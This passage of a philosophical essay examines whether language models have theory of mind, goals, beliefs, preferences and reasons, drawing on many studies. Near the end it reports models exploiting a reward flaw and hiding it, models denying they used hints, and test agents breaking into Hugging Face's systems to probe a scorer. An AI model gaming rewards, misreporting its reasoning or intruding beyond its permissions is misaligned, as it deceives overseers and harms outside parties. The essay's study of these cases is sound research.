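| The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Sam's cousin tells her the truth and she believes him | Popcorn | Popcorn |

Kosinski then swapped "popcorn" and "chocolate" throughout, which made eight stories. He asked about the contents and the belief in each story, and a model solved the task only if it got all 16 answers right. A model that chose between the two words at random would solve it once in 65,536 attempts. A model that always assumed Sam was wrong would fail the three stories in which she is right.

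GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which is about how well six-year-olds do on ordinary false-belief tests. It solved 90% of the tasks with containers and 60% of those with moved objects. GPT-3.5 solved 20% overall. An earlier model in the GPT-3 family solved 60% of the revised tasks without the true-belief control stories but only 20% with them. Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. At first the model predicted that Sam would say "popcorn". It began to favour "chocolate" after the sentence about the label, and predicted it with certainty after the sentence stating that she did not look inside.

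In Ullman's transparent-bag case, Sam can see the popcorn inside, so the right answer is "popcorn" whatever the label says. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" as her belief. It was also inconsistent, favouring "popcorn" by 58% to 36% when completing a sentence about what she was delighted to have found and loved eating. An accidental extra space in the prompt made it favour "chocolate" there too.

Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail with a transparent bag because it does not understand transparency. That is a fair point, but some of Ullman's other variations do not involve transparency. When Sam could not read the label, GPT-3.5 still assigned a 98% probability to "chocolate" as what she believed was in the bag. When she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the false label herself, the figure was 87%. In another story, Mark himself moves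 John's cat from a basket to a box, yet GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the basket as the place where Mark thinks the cat is. These errors have little in common except that each wrong answer would be right in the familiar story.

### Tactless remarks

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used a wider range of tests. They gave each test to three models in 15 separate chats per model, and to about 50 people. Besides false beliefs, the tests covered irony, hints, tactless remarks (faux pas) and "strange stories" about things like misdirection. The table compares the models' scores with people's:

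| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Irony | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Hints | Higher | No clear difference | Lower |
| Strange stories | Higher | No clear difference | Lower |
| Faux pas | Lower | Lower | Higher |

The researchers were suspicious of the last row because the weakest model had the best score. In one of the stories, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but it usually answered that the story didn't specify what Lisa knew. When the researchers asked instead whether the character more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right.

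LLaMA2 did well on the original test because the right answer was always that the speaker did not know, so a model could get full marks by always assuming ignorance. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker did not know, suggested that she did, or suggested neither. GPT-4's answers changed in the right direction, as people's did. LLaMA2 hardly distinguished remarks suggesting that the speaker knew from neutral ones, and it claimed in every story that somebody had said something offensive. Without the new stories, LLaMA2 would have looked like a better mindreader than GPT-4, although it was worse.

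Strachan and colleagues also gave altered false-belief stories like Ullman's to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues report that the models still did significantly worse, but the changes were not trivial for people either. They suggest that the written format may partly explain people's errors. In a puppet show, nobody would mention that Sam cannot taste the popcorn through the bag. A reader who is told this may suspect that it matters and conclude that Sam will have to rely on the label.

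Results for more recent models are mixed. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models cope better with altered stories, but van Duijn and colleagues report that models still tend to apply false-belief reasoning to a story that looks like a classic test even when the character's belief is true. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini choose actions in simulated social situations. The model did poorly throughout, and no better on questions about beliefs than on questions about beliefs about beliefs. The paper takes this similarity as a sign that the model was not attributing beliefs at all, but a model that was just bad at choosing actions would also do poorly on both. GPT-4o-mini was also small even for its time, so its failure is weak evidence about the largest current models.

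### Matching people, or adapting to them

Hu and colleagues think that more stories will not settle the matter. They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. If it touches its forehead, psychologists conclude that it recognises itself. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself, though the test might still be a good one for children.

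Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask whether a model uses the same computations as people, and test this by varying the situation while keeping the principle the same. For example, a system might learn from watching a character save effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. Researchers could then check whether it expects the character to go through a hole in a wall instead of walking round the wall. Hu and colleagues also warn that companies may keep training their models on published failures, so a model that copes with transparent bags may have learned only about transparent bags. For a similar reason, Ullman refused to publish a systematic way of generating new variations.

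Their advice about testing is good, but the standard behind it is hard to apply. Psychologists still disagree about whether people use a theory, simulation or both to understand others, so nobody can say exactly which human computations a model should share.

A second criticism is that the tests ask models to predict other people but not to do anything about it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. They measure the first by how far the predictions differ from what the other agent does. They measure the second by regret, which is the total reward the model misses by not making the best response:

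regret = sum over all rounds of (reward of the best response − reward the model received)

In their simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point and a loss cost 1 point. Against an opponent that always plays Rock, a player who always answers with Paper has a regret of zero, and a player who chooses at random loses about one point of possible reward per round. The researchers asked the models both to play and to predict their opponent's next move, and calculated how well each model would have done by acting on its own predictions:

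| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it acted on them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, trained for chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| A simple program with no language model | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

LLaMA-2 70B nearly always predicted that its opponent would play Rock, but it played little better than chance. These results show that we can't assume a language model will act on its predictions, as we assume a person who expects Rock will play Paper. A high score on written stories may therefore be a poor guide to how a model treats its users. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may well do better at such a simple game.

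But the last row of the table shows that adapting to others does not require reading minds. The program predicts its opponent by counting past moves, and it chooses its own moves by trying them out and learning which ones earn points. Nobody would credit it with a theory of mind in the ordinary sense. Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence because they define the capacity by the problem it solves. The chimpanzee problem therefore arises again. A test against an opponent that always plays Rock can't distinguish a mindreader from a behaviour-reader, because the opponent's behaviour is all either needs to know. A better test would use an opponent that sometimes acts on false information, so that a player who relied only on past rounds would predict wrongly.

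### Who believes what, inside a network

Researchers can try to alter a network's internal representation of what another agent has seen, but psychologists have no comparable way to alter what a chimpanzee thinks its rival has seen.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read particular information from a network's internal numbers. The probes could detect what the main character believed and, separately, what was really the case. This alone would be weak evidence, because a network may contain information it never uses. So Zhu and colleagues shifted the internal numbers in the directions the probes had found. This changed how well the models did on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks not used to train the probes.

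That last result bears directly on the behaviour-reading problem. If a model had a separate rule for each kind of question, there would be little reason to expect a change that affects one kind to affect the others. We would expect a common effect if the model has something like a belief between the evidence and the answer. However, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that small changes in a prompt can disturb a model's representation of a character's belief while its representation of the facts remains fairly stable, which fits Ullman's results well. They also found that representations of beliefs were better in larger models and in those with more training to follow instructions.

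*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a step-by-step account of how a model might do this. Suppose Sam fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither watches the other. Asked what Sam believes is in the bottle, the model would proceed as follows:

1. While reading the story, it gives each character, object and drink a label for its order of appearance. Sam, the bottle and beer are each first of their kind.
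2. It stores the labels of the character and the object together with the label of the drink. So "first character, first object" is tied to "first drink".
3. The question mentions Sam and the bottle. The model uses their labels to look back and retrieve "first drink".
4. It uses that label to look back again and retrieve the word "beer".

Researchers can test this hypothesis about internal variables by taking the state that supposedly carries a label in one story and copying it into another. If this changes the label for Sam's drink from first to second, the model's answer should change from "beer" to "coffee" even though the text is the same. The paper reports interventions of this kind that changed the model's answer as predicted.

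The example requires hardly any mindreading, though. As long as no character watches another, "What does Sam believe is in the bottle?" has the same answer as "What did Sam put in the bottle?", so a record of who did what is enough to answer both. The answers can differ once Carla refills the bottle, because Sam's belief then depends on whether Sam saw her. The paper also studies stories in which one character can observe another, and reports a further lookback that updates the observer's beliefs with what the observed character did. These stories are closer to what Kosinski's tests require.

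Even with that addition, the mechanism looks more like Apperly and Butterfill's registrations than like a theory of how minds work. It links a person to an object and a state, then looks up the state. One could test for the difference with a story about a man who has two names, in which only one of two characters knows that both names are his. A model that stored only registrations would apply the other character's beliefs about the man under one name to him under both, like predicting that Lois Lane thinks Clark Kent can fly because she thinks Superman can. The story would have to be new, since every large model has been trained on text about Superman.

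It is also unclear whether models use these representations when nobody asks about beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest three reasons why a model might predict well but act badly: it may lack the capacity, have the capacity but not use it spontaneously, or have representations of beliefs that aren't connected to how it chooses actions. Prompting a model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own can improve its play, which supports the second explanation. Van Duijn and colleagues think the decisive experiment would be to alter a model's representations of beliefs while it plays a cooperative game such as Hanabi. Players in Hanabi see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints, so they must constantly consider what the others know. Van Duijn and colleagues know of nobody who has run this experiment.

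### Sympathy

These experiments don't involve sharing feelings or caring about anyone, both of which Adam Smith thought were central to our dealings with one another. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he wrote that we cannot directly feel what others feel, so we imagine ourselves in their place and come to feel something similar, though usually weaker. His account resembles simulation theory but is mainly about feelings. He thought we learn to judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would feel about it.

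Sophie de Grouchy translated Smith's book into French and in 1798 published her own *Letters on Sympathy* with it. She thought Smith had described sympathy without explaining where it comes from. In her account, sympathy begins in the body, because seeing or thinking of somebody else's pain revives some of the pain we have felt ourselves. An infant also depends on the person who feeds and comforts it, so its pleasure and pain become closely tied to that person. As the child grows, it extends this sympathy to other people and begins to reflect on it. It finds that relieving others' pain is pleasant and that having caused it is painful even long afterwards. De Grouchy thought our ideas of right and wrong develop from such feelings.

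In their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Rushing and Herrmann explain that Buckner proposes that engineers build on this tradition. If moral sentiments grow from a child's bond with its caregivers, artificial systems might acquire concern for others in a similar way.

It is easy to see why Rushing and Herrmann find the proposal too sketchy to guide anyone if one tries to write it down. The simplest way to make a system trained by reinforcement learning care about others would be to include them in its reward:

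total reward = own reward + s × estimated wellbeing of others

The number s determines how much others matter to the system. With s at zero, a system that reads minds well is like a pickpocket who understands other people but doesn't care about them. An engineer who chose s by hand would leave out the development that de Grouchy thought essential. The system might also learn to raise the estimate without helping anybody, for instance by getting people to say they are happy when they are not.

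To follow de Grouchy more closely, the engineer would have to make the system depend on somebody, and it isn't obvious what that means for a network. Language models already depend on people in one sense, because human raters decide which answers training reinforces. This may teach a model to be kind, but it may equally teach it to flatter, as children also learn to do. De Grouchy would say that a child also knows pain and comfort at first hand, and that this is why another person's pain moves the child. If this first-hand experience is essential, her account applies only to machines that feel something, and functional tests cannot show which machines those are. If it isn't essential, Buckner needs to say what should take its place. De Grouchy thought that remorse and the pleasure of doing good preserve a person's concern for others, and Buckner also needs to explain what would preserve the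 system's concern once it no longer depended on anyone.

Mindreading without sympathy is still a kind of social cognition. A successful swindler has to know what his victims believe and want, and we would not deny that he understands people just because he does not care about them. A good doctor can treat her patients' nausea without feeling it herself. So if social cognition means working out what others think and feel and dealing with them accordingly, a machine that felt nothing could have it.

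But caring may improve the mindreading itself. In 2018 Lindsay Drayton and colleagues studied male prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, which involves callousness and a lack of remorse. Those with more psychopathic traits could take another person's point of view when the task required it, but were less likely to do so automatically. They are a little like the language models that predict Rock when asked but then don't act on the prediction. The causes are probably very different, since a model may just need a better prompt. Still, somebody who cares about Mary will notice that she is heading for the cupboard without first being asked about her beliefs.

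A machine could also be built to notice such things and to fetch water whenever a passenger looks ill. De Grouchy would ask whether it fetched the water for Mary's sake, which depends on whether a machine can do anything for a reason.

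## Rational agency

A vending machine and a steward can both give Mary a bottle of water. A coin causes the machine to release the bottle. The steward fetches it because he thinks that Mary feels ill and that water would help. His thoughts cause his action, just as the coin causes the release, but they also count in favour of the action, so he acts for a reason.

Philosophers disagree about how much acting for reasons requires. Some require only that an agent pursue a goal, while others require that it be able to think about its own reasons. Three systems are useful for testing these conditions: a thermostat that turns on a heater below 20 degrees, DQN (the network that learned to play Atari games) and a travel assistant. The assistant is a language model with a harness, and its task is to get Mary to a conference without putting her on a ferry.

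### Pursuing a goal

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung calls a system goal-directed in a minimal sense if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and keeps to them when disturbed. He uses "aims for" in Dennett's sense, so we may ascribe a goal to a system whenever doing so helps us predict or explain its behaviour. Bacteria are goal-directed in this sense, but a pocket calculator isn't, because it has no state that it keeps returning to.

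The thermostat arguably passes too, since it brings the room back to 20 degrees after somebody opens a window. But an ice pack on its sensor will make it overheat the room. DQN can handle thousands of different screens, but only in its game. If the railway cancels Mary's train and the assistant finds her a bus, it has pursued the same goal by different means, which the thermostat can't do.

In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried to turn this idea into a formal test. They proposed that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If an electrician rewired the heater so that "on" cooled the room, the thermostat would leave it on as the room got colder, so the thermostat fails the test. DQN would pass during training, because it could learn that left and right had been swapped on the joystick. The assistant might pass with no further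 training, if it noticed from an error message that a booking command had changed.

This test gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure degrees instead. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, and runs one way. They ask how much better we predict its moves by supposing that it wants the cheese than by tossing a coin:

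score = average log(probability predicted from the goal) − log(probability by chance)

The prediction allows for mistakes, because it assumes the mouse behaves as randomly as its success rate permits. If the mouse always finds the cheese, the score is 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69. If it runs the right way 80% of the time, the score is −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since its avoidance would not be accidental either.

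Scores add up over successive decisions, so a thermostat that chooses correctly between "on" and "off" every minute for an hour scores 60 × 0.69, or about 41. That score is strong evidence for something we already knew, that the thermostat doesn't switch the heater at random.

A system might also do badly because it is incapable or because it doesn't use the capabilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this definition:

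GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) ÷ (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

R is the total reward, E[ ] is its average, π is the system's actual way of choosing actions, and π₀ is choosing at random. The maximum is over every way of choosing, π*, that a system with capabilities c could follow. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong heights. A model could measure each block any number of times and average the results. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and it could reach 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only task. Its score is then (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 scored below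 1, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

They describe this as a failure of motivation, but it may be a failure of organisation. A cook who can make a good sauce and roast a chicken may still burn the sauce when she has to do both at once, and we wouldn't conclude that she didn't care about it. The definition depends on what c includes, and c could reasonably include the ability to combine tasks. A working thermostat would score 1, since it does everything it can, so we can't use this measure to determine whether something acts for reasons either.

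*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds evidence from the internal states of a language model that had to find its way across a grid to a goal. Probes recovered a rough map from these states, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Measures of success alone can't reveal whether such a map guided the moves, and this consistency isn't enough to show that it did.

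### Acting because of what a state represents

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that in action, a thought must cause behaviour because of what the thought represents, and not just because of its physical properties. He contrasted this with a soprano's high note shattering a glass. The words she is singing may mean something, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, summarises Dretske's account in three conditions:

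1. Some internal state is correlated with a feature of the surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and pecking in that state brings food. The connection between the state and pecking grows stronger because the state occurs when red pellets are present. So what the state indicates helps explain why the bird now pecks.

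The thermostat's metal strip bends in the cold and turns on the heater, which satisfies the first condition. But an engineer made that connection, and the thermostat didn't learn it. Dennett asked why learning should matter so much, when evolution or a designer could produce the same arrangement. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement a thermostat would be an agent, and so would a plant whose flowers change colour in high summer. The requirement needs a fuller defence, as he grants, because his reply works only for those who are already sure that thermostats don't act.

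Butlin's main objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy for a network to meet. For example, an image classifier develops an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects this pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation. The classifier meets all three conditions, yet it isn't trying to achieve anything.

Unlike an image classifier's outputs, DQN's moves affect what it faces next, and its learning rule credits each move with the later rewards it makes possible. Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it learns to select outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value, which is their value as a means to later success. On this view, DQN is an agent and remains one after training stops, because its learning still explains its moves.

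Engineers could record DQN's choices in millions of situations and train a second network to copy them. Butlin's proposal leads him to deny that the copy would be an agent, however well it played, because its training didn't depend on the results of its moves. This is plausible as a claim about why the two networks came to play as they do, but hard to accept as a claim about what they can do now. If a capacity is something a system can do across a range of situations, and the copy matches DQN in all of them, then the copy has the same capacities, and its history is only evidence about them.

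Butlin also denied in 2022 that language models trained only to predict text are agents. During that training, the model's predictions don't affect which word comes next, because the document supplies it. He noted that some models also receive reinforcement learning, which matters more now than it did then. A model that learns from a rating of its whole reply can learn to choose early words for what they make possible later. Engineers also train models on long tasks with tools, where one command determines what the model finds next. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) observes that such training can help these systems pursue goals over longer periods. If the travel assistant learned in this way to check timetables before booking, it meets Butlin's standard, as DQN does.

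### Habits, plans and evidence

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made the rats ill after they ate the pellets. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less. Pressing no longer produced pellets, so the rats had no new pellets to learn from. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what the pellets were now worth. Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing, apparently from habit.

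DQN is like the rats that were trained for longer. It learns a value for each action in each situation, but has no separate record of what the action leads to and how good that result is. If its designers changed the score for breaking a brick to minus one point, it would keep breaking bricks until it had relearned its values. Butlin describes another program, R-Max, that keeps two tables. One records which situation each action tends to lead to, and the other records how much reward each situation brings. Before acting, R-Max looks several steps ahead and adds up the rewards, so changing a single entry in the reward table can change its next move.

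Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search ahead like this can reasonably be said to act for reasons, since they represent facts that favour a move and choose the move because of those facts. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a similar condition for agency itself, the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. DQN would then not be an agent, although it is one on Butlin's account. The two accounts agree about how DQN works, so their disagreement over it is mostly about how to use the word "agent".

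It is harder to say what makes a step in thought reasoning, and not just a habit like going from salt to pepper. If the steward thinks that Mary is pale and on a rough sea, and concludes that she is seasick, he seems to do more, because he takes the first thought to support the second. Paul Boghossian made such "taking" a condition of all inference. It can't always be a further belief, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895:

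1. The steward believes A, that Mary is pale on a rough sea, and infers B, that she is seasick.
2. Suppose that he can do this only if he also believes C, that A supports B.
3. He now has to get from A and C to B, which is another inference.
4. So he also needs to believe D, that A and C together support B, and so on without end.

If every inference needed its rule added as a further premise, a thinker would never reach the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue in *Inferential Transitions* that the rule is instead built into the thinker's cognitive architecture, where it guides the step without being another premise. Their account requires representations with sentence-like structure, which a neural network may or may not have.

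Buckner requires less for rationality, and he thinks that many animals achieve rational cognition. His book sorts rationality into tiers, and a creature can be rational in a lower tier without being able to discuss its reasons. To describe the minimum that counts as inference, he combines Locke's idea that we can grasp directly that one thought supports another with the idea that practical inferences are fundamentally judgements about categories. For example, a monkey that sees something coiled on a path may compare it with the snakes it has met. If it runs from a close match but looks again at a poor one, its conclusion depends on how well the evidence fits, even though it has never formulated a rule.

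A long list of associations might produce the same behaviour as inference, but there may be no sharp line between the two. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* defends a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences in language. A practical test is to change the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes when it should, and only then. The thermostat fails because it can't use other evidence to correct its sensor's reading. The travel assistant should reconsider the bus if it learns that the road is closed, but not if somebody rewrites Mary's request in capital letters. Ward notes that language models sometimes respond to irrelevant features of a prompt. A model that does so often is a poor reasoner, though people also respond to irrelevant features, such as when they buy more because a price ends in 99.

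### Beliefs

To act on the thought that Mary is ill, the steward presumably has to believe it. Dung adopts conditions for belief from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. The information must be separable from the system's goals, so that the system can combine it with other information and use it for different goals. The information must also have some structure, usually with elements that stand for things and their properties, and it must change with new evidence.

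The thermostat's bent strip both indicates cold and triggers heating, and these two functions can't be separated. The assistant is more flexible because it can use the same fact for different purposes. Once it has read that the railway has cancelled the train, it can find a bus, warn Mary or claim a refund.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein ask more directly which internal states of a language model could count as beliefs. Their paper of 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposes four conditions:

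- Accuracy: the states mostly track the truth on subjects where the model should know it.
- Coherence: they fit together logically. If a state gives "the train will run" a probability of 0.9, the corresponding state for "the train won't run" should give 0.1.
- Uniformity: they represent truth in the same way for trains, capitals and chemistry.
- Use: the model relies on them to produce its outputs.

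A probe can meet the first condition and fail the second. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, and found that they often failed when the sentences contained "not". Such a probe may instead be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as how commonplace a sentence is. To test whether the model uses a state, researchers have to alter the state and see whether the model's answers and choices change.

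Chalmers has a more ambitious aim, thought logging, in which a program would continuously record what a system believes and wants, and how strongly. For the assistant, the log might include "believes, 0.95: the train is cancelled" and "wants: Mary arrives by noon". Current methods fall short of this. A probe finds only the beliefs that somebody thought to look for. Methods that list the concepts active in a network may yield "train" and "cancelled" without revealing whether the model believes the train is cancelled, hopes so or is considering the possibility. The log would also need a standard such as Herrmann and Levinstein's, because without one its entries would be guesses.

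### Preferences

Suppose the assistant prefers the bus to the plane, the train to the bus, and the plane to the train. It holds a plane ticket and will pay £1 to exchange any ticket for one it prefers. It gives a dealer the plane ticket and £1 for the bus ticket, then the bus ticket and £1 for the train ticket, and then the train ticket and £1 for the plane ticket. The assistant now holds the plane ticket again and has lost £3, and after a hundred rounds it will have lost £300.

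Philosophers call this a money pump, and use it to argue that rational preferences can't be circular. The assistant might see what the dealer was doing and keep its money by refusing the first trade, but it would still have no settled answer to which ticket it wants. An agent that gives each option a single number and picks the highest can't choose in a circular way, so coherence is a reasonable sign that a set of choices comes from one ranking. Coherence isn't sufficient for having preferences, though, because the thermostat's choices are never circular either.

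Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for this kind of coherence in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described several hundred possible outcomes and had models choose between pairs of them, many times and in both orders. They then looked for numbers that would account for the choices:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average value that the model seems to place on an outcome, σ² is how much this value varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If μ is 1 for x and 0 for y, and σ² is 0.5 for each, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. Circles also became rarer as models grew, with a probability below 1% in the largest. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, since two of the eight possible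 patterns of choices do.

This is good evidence that the larger models' choices follow a fairly stable ranking, but weaker evidence that the models care about the outcomes. A model that had merely learned how people rank such things would also consistently choose saving a life over receiving a toaster. Forcing a choice also produces an answer when the model has no preference. Averaging over the two orders deals with some of these cases, but not every effect of wording.

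In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied the cultural values that models express in surveys and found that the results were very sensitive to how the questions were presented. People are also sensitive to wording, so this doesn't show that models have no preferences. But if an apparent preference reverses when the options swap places, it is probably an artifact of the question. A firmer test would offer the model a real choice during a task, where acting on the preference would make its other goals harder to achieve. If the assistant says it prefers trains but never accepts a slower journey or a higher price to book one, we should doubt what it says.

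### Thinking about reasons

Davidson argued that a dog can't believe anything or act for reasons, because it has no language. If a dog chases a cat towards an oak, and the cat climbs a maple at the last moment, the dog might bark up the oak. Most of us would say that it thinks the cat is in the oak. But Davidson argued that only a creature that can be surprised has beliefs. To be surprised, in his view, is to realise that what one believed was false, which requires the concept of belief. He thought that a creature could get this concept only by using language with others.

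Christine Korsgaard also connects reasons with reflection. She thinks people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act. Dung suggests that a system with beliefs is an intentional agent if it can represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and use that reflection to accept or reject them. He leaves open whether a system must be able to do this to be an intentional agent.

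Requiring reflection for every action would be hard to defend. Drivers brake for children without reflecting on why, and toddlers can fetch a stool to reach a biscuit long before they can discuss their motives. The steward may also have gone for the water without reflecting on his own thinking. Reflection is probably better understood as a further ability that lets an agent correct its reasons.

The thermostat and DQN clearly lack the ability to reflect on reasons, since neither can assess whether its goal is worth pursuing. The assistant can at least produce the right kind of text. When asked why it chose the bus, it may cite Mary's seasickness, discuss an objection and change the booking. The evidence that animals act on reasons is usually better than the evidence that they reflect on them. The reverse may be true of language models, because they learned from huge amounts of text in which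 people give reasons.

Dung avoids ranking such different systems on one scale. He describes agency by five dimensions. Applied to the three examples, they give roughly this:

| Dimension | Thermostat | DQN | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Fairly low, since it relies on learned habits | Higher, if it compares possible outcomes |
| Autonomy: starting by itself and learning | Starts by itself but learns nothing | Plays without prompting, and learned how | Usually waits for a request, then works alone |
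| Efficacy: affecting the world without help | Heats a real room | Affects only a game | Makes real bookings, unless a person must approve them |
| Planning | None | Learned sensitivity to later rewards | Can plan a journey of several stages |
| Intentionality: acting for reasons | None | None | Disputed |

The thermostat does better than DQN on efficacy. This would be absurd if agency were a single quantity, but it is harmless in a profile. The drawback is that we can't tell from the profile whether the assistant fetched the timetable for a reason. That depends on the last row, and so partly on whether the reasons the assistant states are the ones it acts on.

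### Do the stated reasons do the work?

The steps that reasoning models write out appear to be an unreliable guide to their reasons. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

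In another experiment, they trained a model in environments with a flaw that let it earn full marks for wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Sometimes it wrote a long justification for the wrong answer instead. William Walden extended the work on hints in 2026 and found that reasoning models would deny having used a hint even when he allowed them to use it and asked them directly.

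These results show that a model's stated reasoning can omit a real cause of its answer, but they do not show that the reasoning never affects the answer. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to work through several steps to benefit from them. The models then revealed much more of what they were doing, presumably because writing out the steps had become part of working out the answer.

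*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the study of the model on the grid, supports the same conclusion. It reports that reasoning reorganised the model's internal states, which then related less to the map and more to the next move. The written steps therefore do affect the model's internal processing, but they may not describe it correctly.

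Engineers could check the travel assistant's stated reason by removing it. If the assistant says it chose the bus because Mary gets seasick, they could delete the note about her seasickness and run the assistant again. If it now books the ferry, the reason was real. If it still books the bus, it may have invented the reason, or it may have had a second one, such as the price. They would have to remove both reasons to find out which.

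### Attributing a motive

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

"Motivated" might mean only that this description makes the agents' behaviour easier to follow. But an engineer who wants to prevent another attack needs to know what would have stopped this one, and the two motives give different predictions. Researchers could repeat the test in a sealed copy of the environment and change one thing at a time:

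| Change | If the agents wanted to understand the scorer | If they wanted the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explain at the start exactly how the scorer works | Far fewer attacks | Little change |
| Leave the answers where the agents can easily read them | Little change | Far fewer attacks |

This experiment is like the one with the rats and the sugar pellets, since it changes what the agents stand to gain without changing the means of getting it. The agents may also have wanted to understand the scorer only to get a high score. If so, either change might reduce the attacks, and so might assuring the agents that nobody would count their scores.

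What the agents wrote is also evidence, and it is easier to obtain. A remark such as "we need to find out how they mark this" would support METR's reading. The experiments with hints are a reason not to rely on such remarks alone. Remarks deserve more weight if they came before the attack and other agents acted on them, because then they helped to cause it. An explanation that an agent gave only afterwards would be much weaker evidence.

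If nobody could rerun the test, we could still look at what the agents did once they were inside. If they passed over readable answers and kept examining the scoring code, it would be hard to explain their behavior as trying to steal the answers. We could learn very little from files they copied without opening.

### Which thing is the agent?

A motive has to belong to an agent. When the travel assistant books a bus, at least three things could be that agent: the model's weights, the particular conversation it is working in, or the helpful character it presents.

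The weights are the most stable candidate for the agent, but by themselves they are a file of numbers that does nothing. They can also be used for opposing goals at once, as when Mary's assistant haggles over a fare with a ticket seller's assistant that runs on the same model. If the weights were the agent, one agent would be trying both to raise the fare and to lower it. It makes more sense to say that there are two agents, each with its own goal, that share weights as identical twins share genes.

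The conversation, together with whatever the harness stores for it, seems a better candidate for the agent than the model does. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt, all of which happens within a particular run. Chalmers likewise thinks that what we talk to is best understood as something like a single thread of conversation, not the model behind it. On Butlin's account, the conversation also needs a history of learning to be an agent, but it can inherit this from the model's weights.

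Some attributes can't be attributed to a single conversation. Mazeika and colleagues collected their models' choices in thousands of separate exchanges, so the preference ranking they found belongs to the weights, or to a character that the weights reliably produce. A character may outlast its weights if a company trains a new model to behave like the old one.

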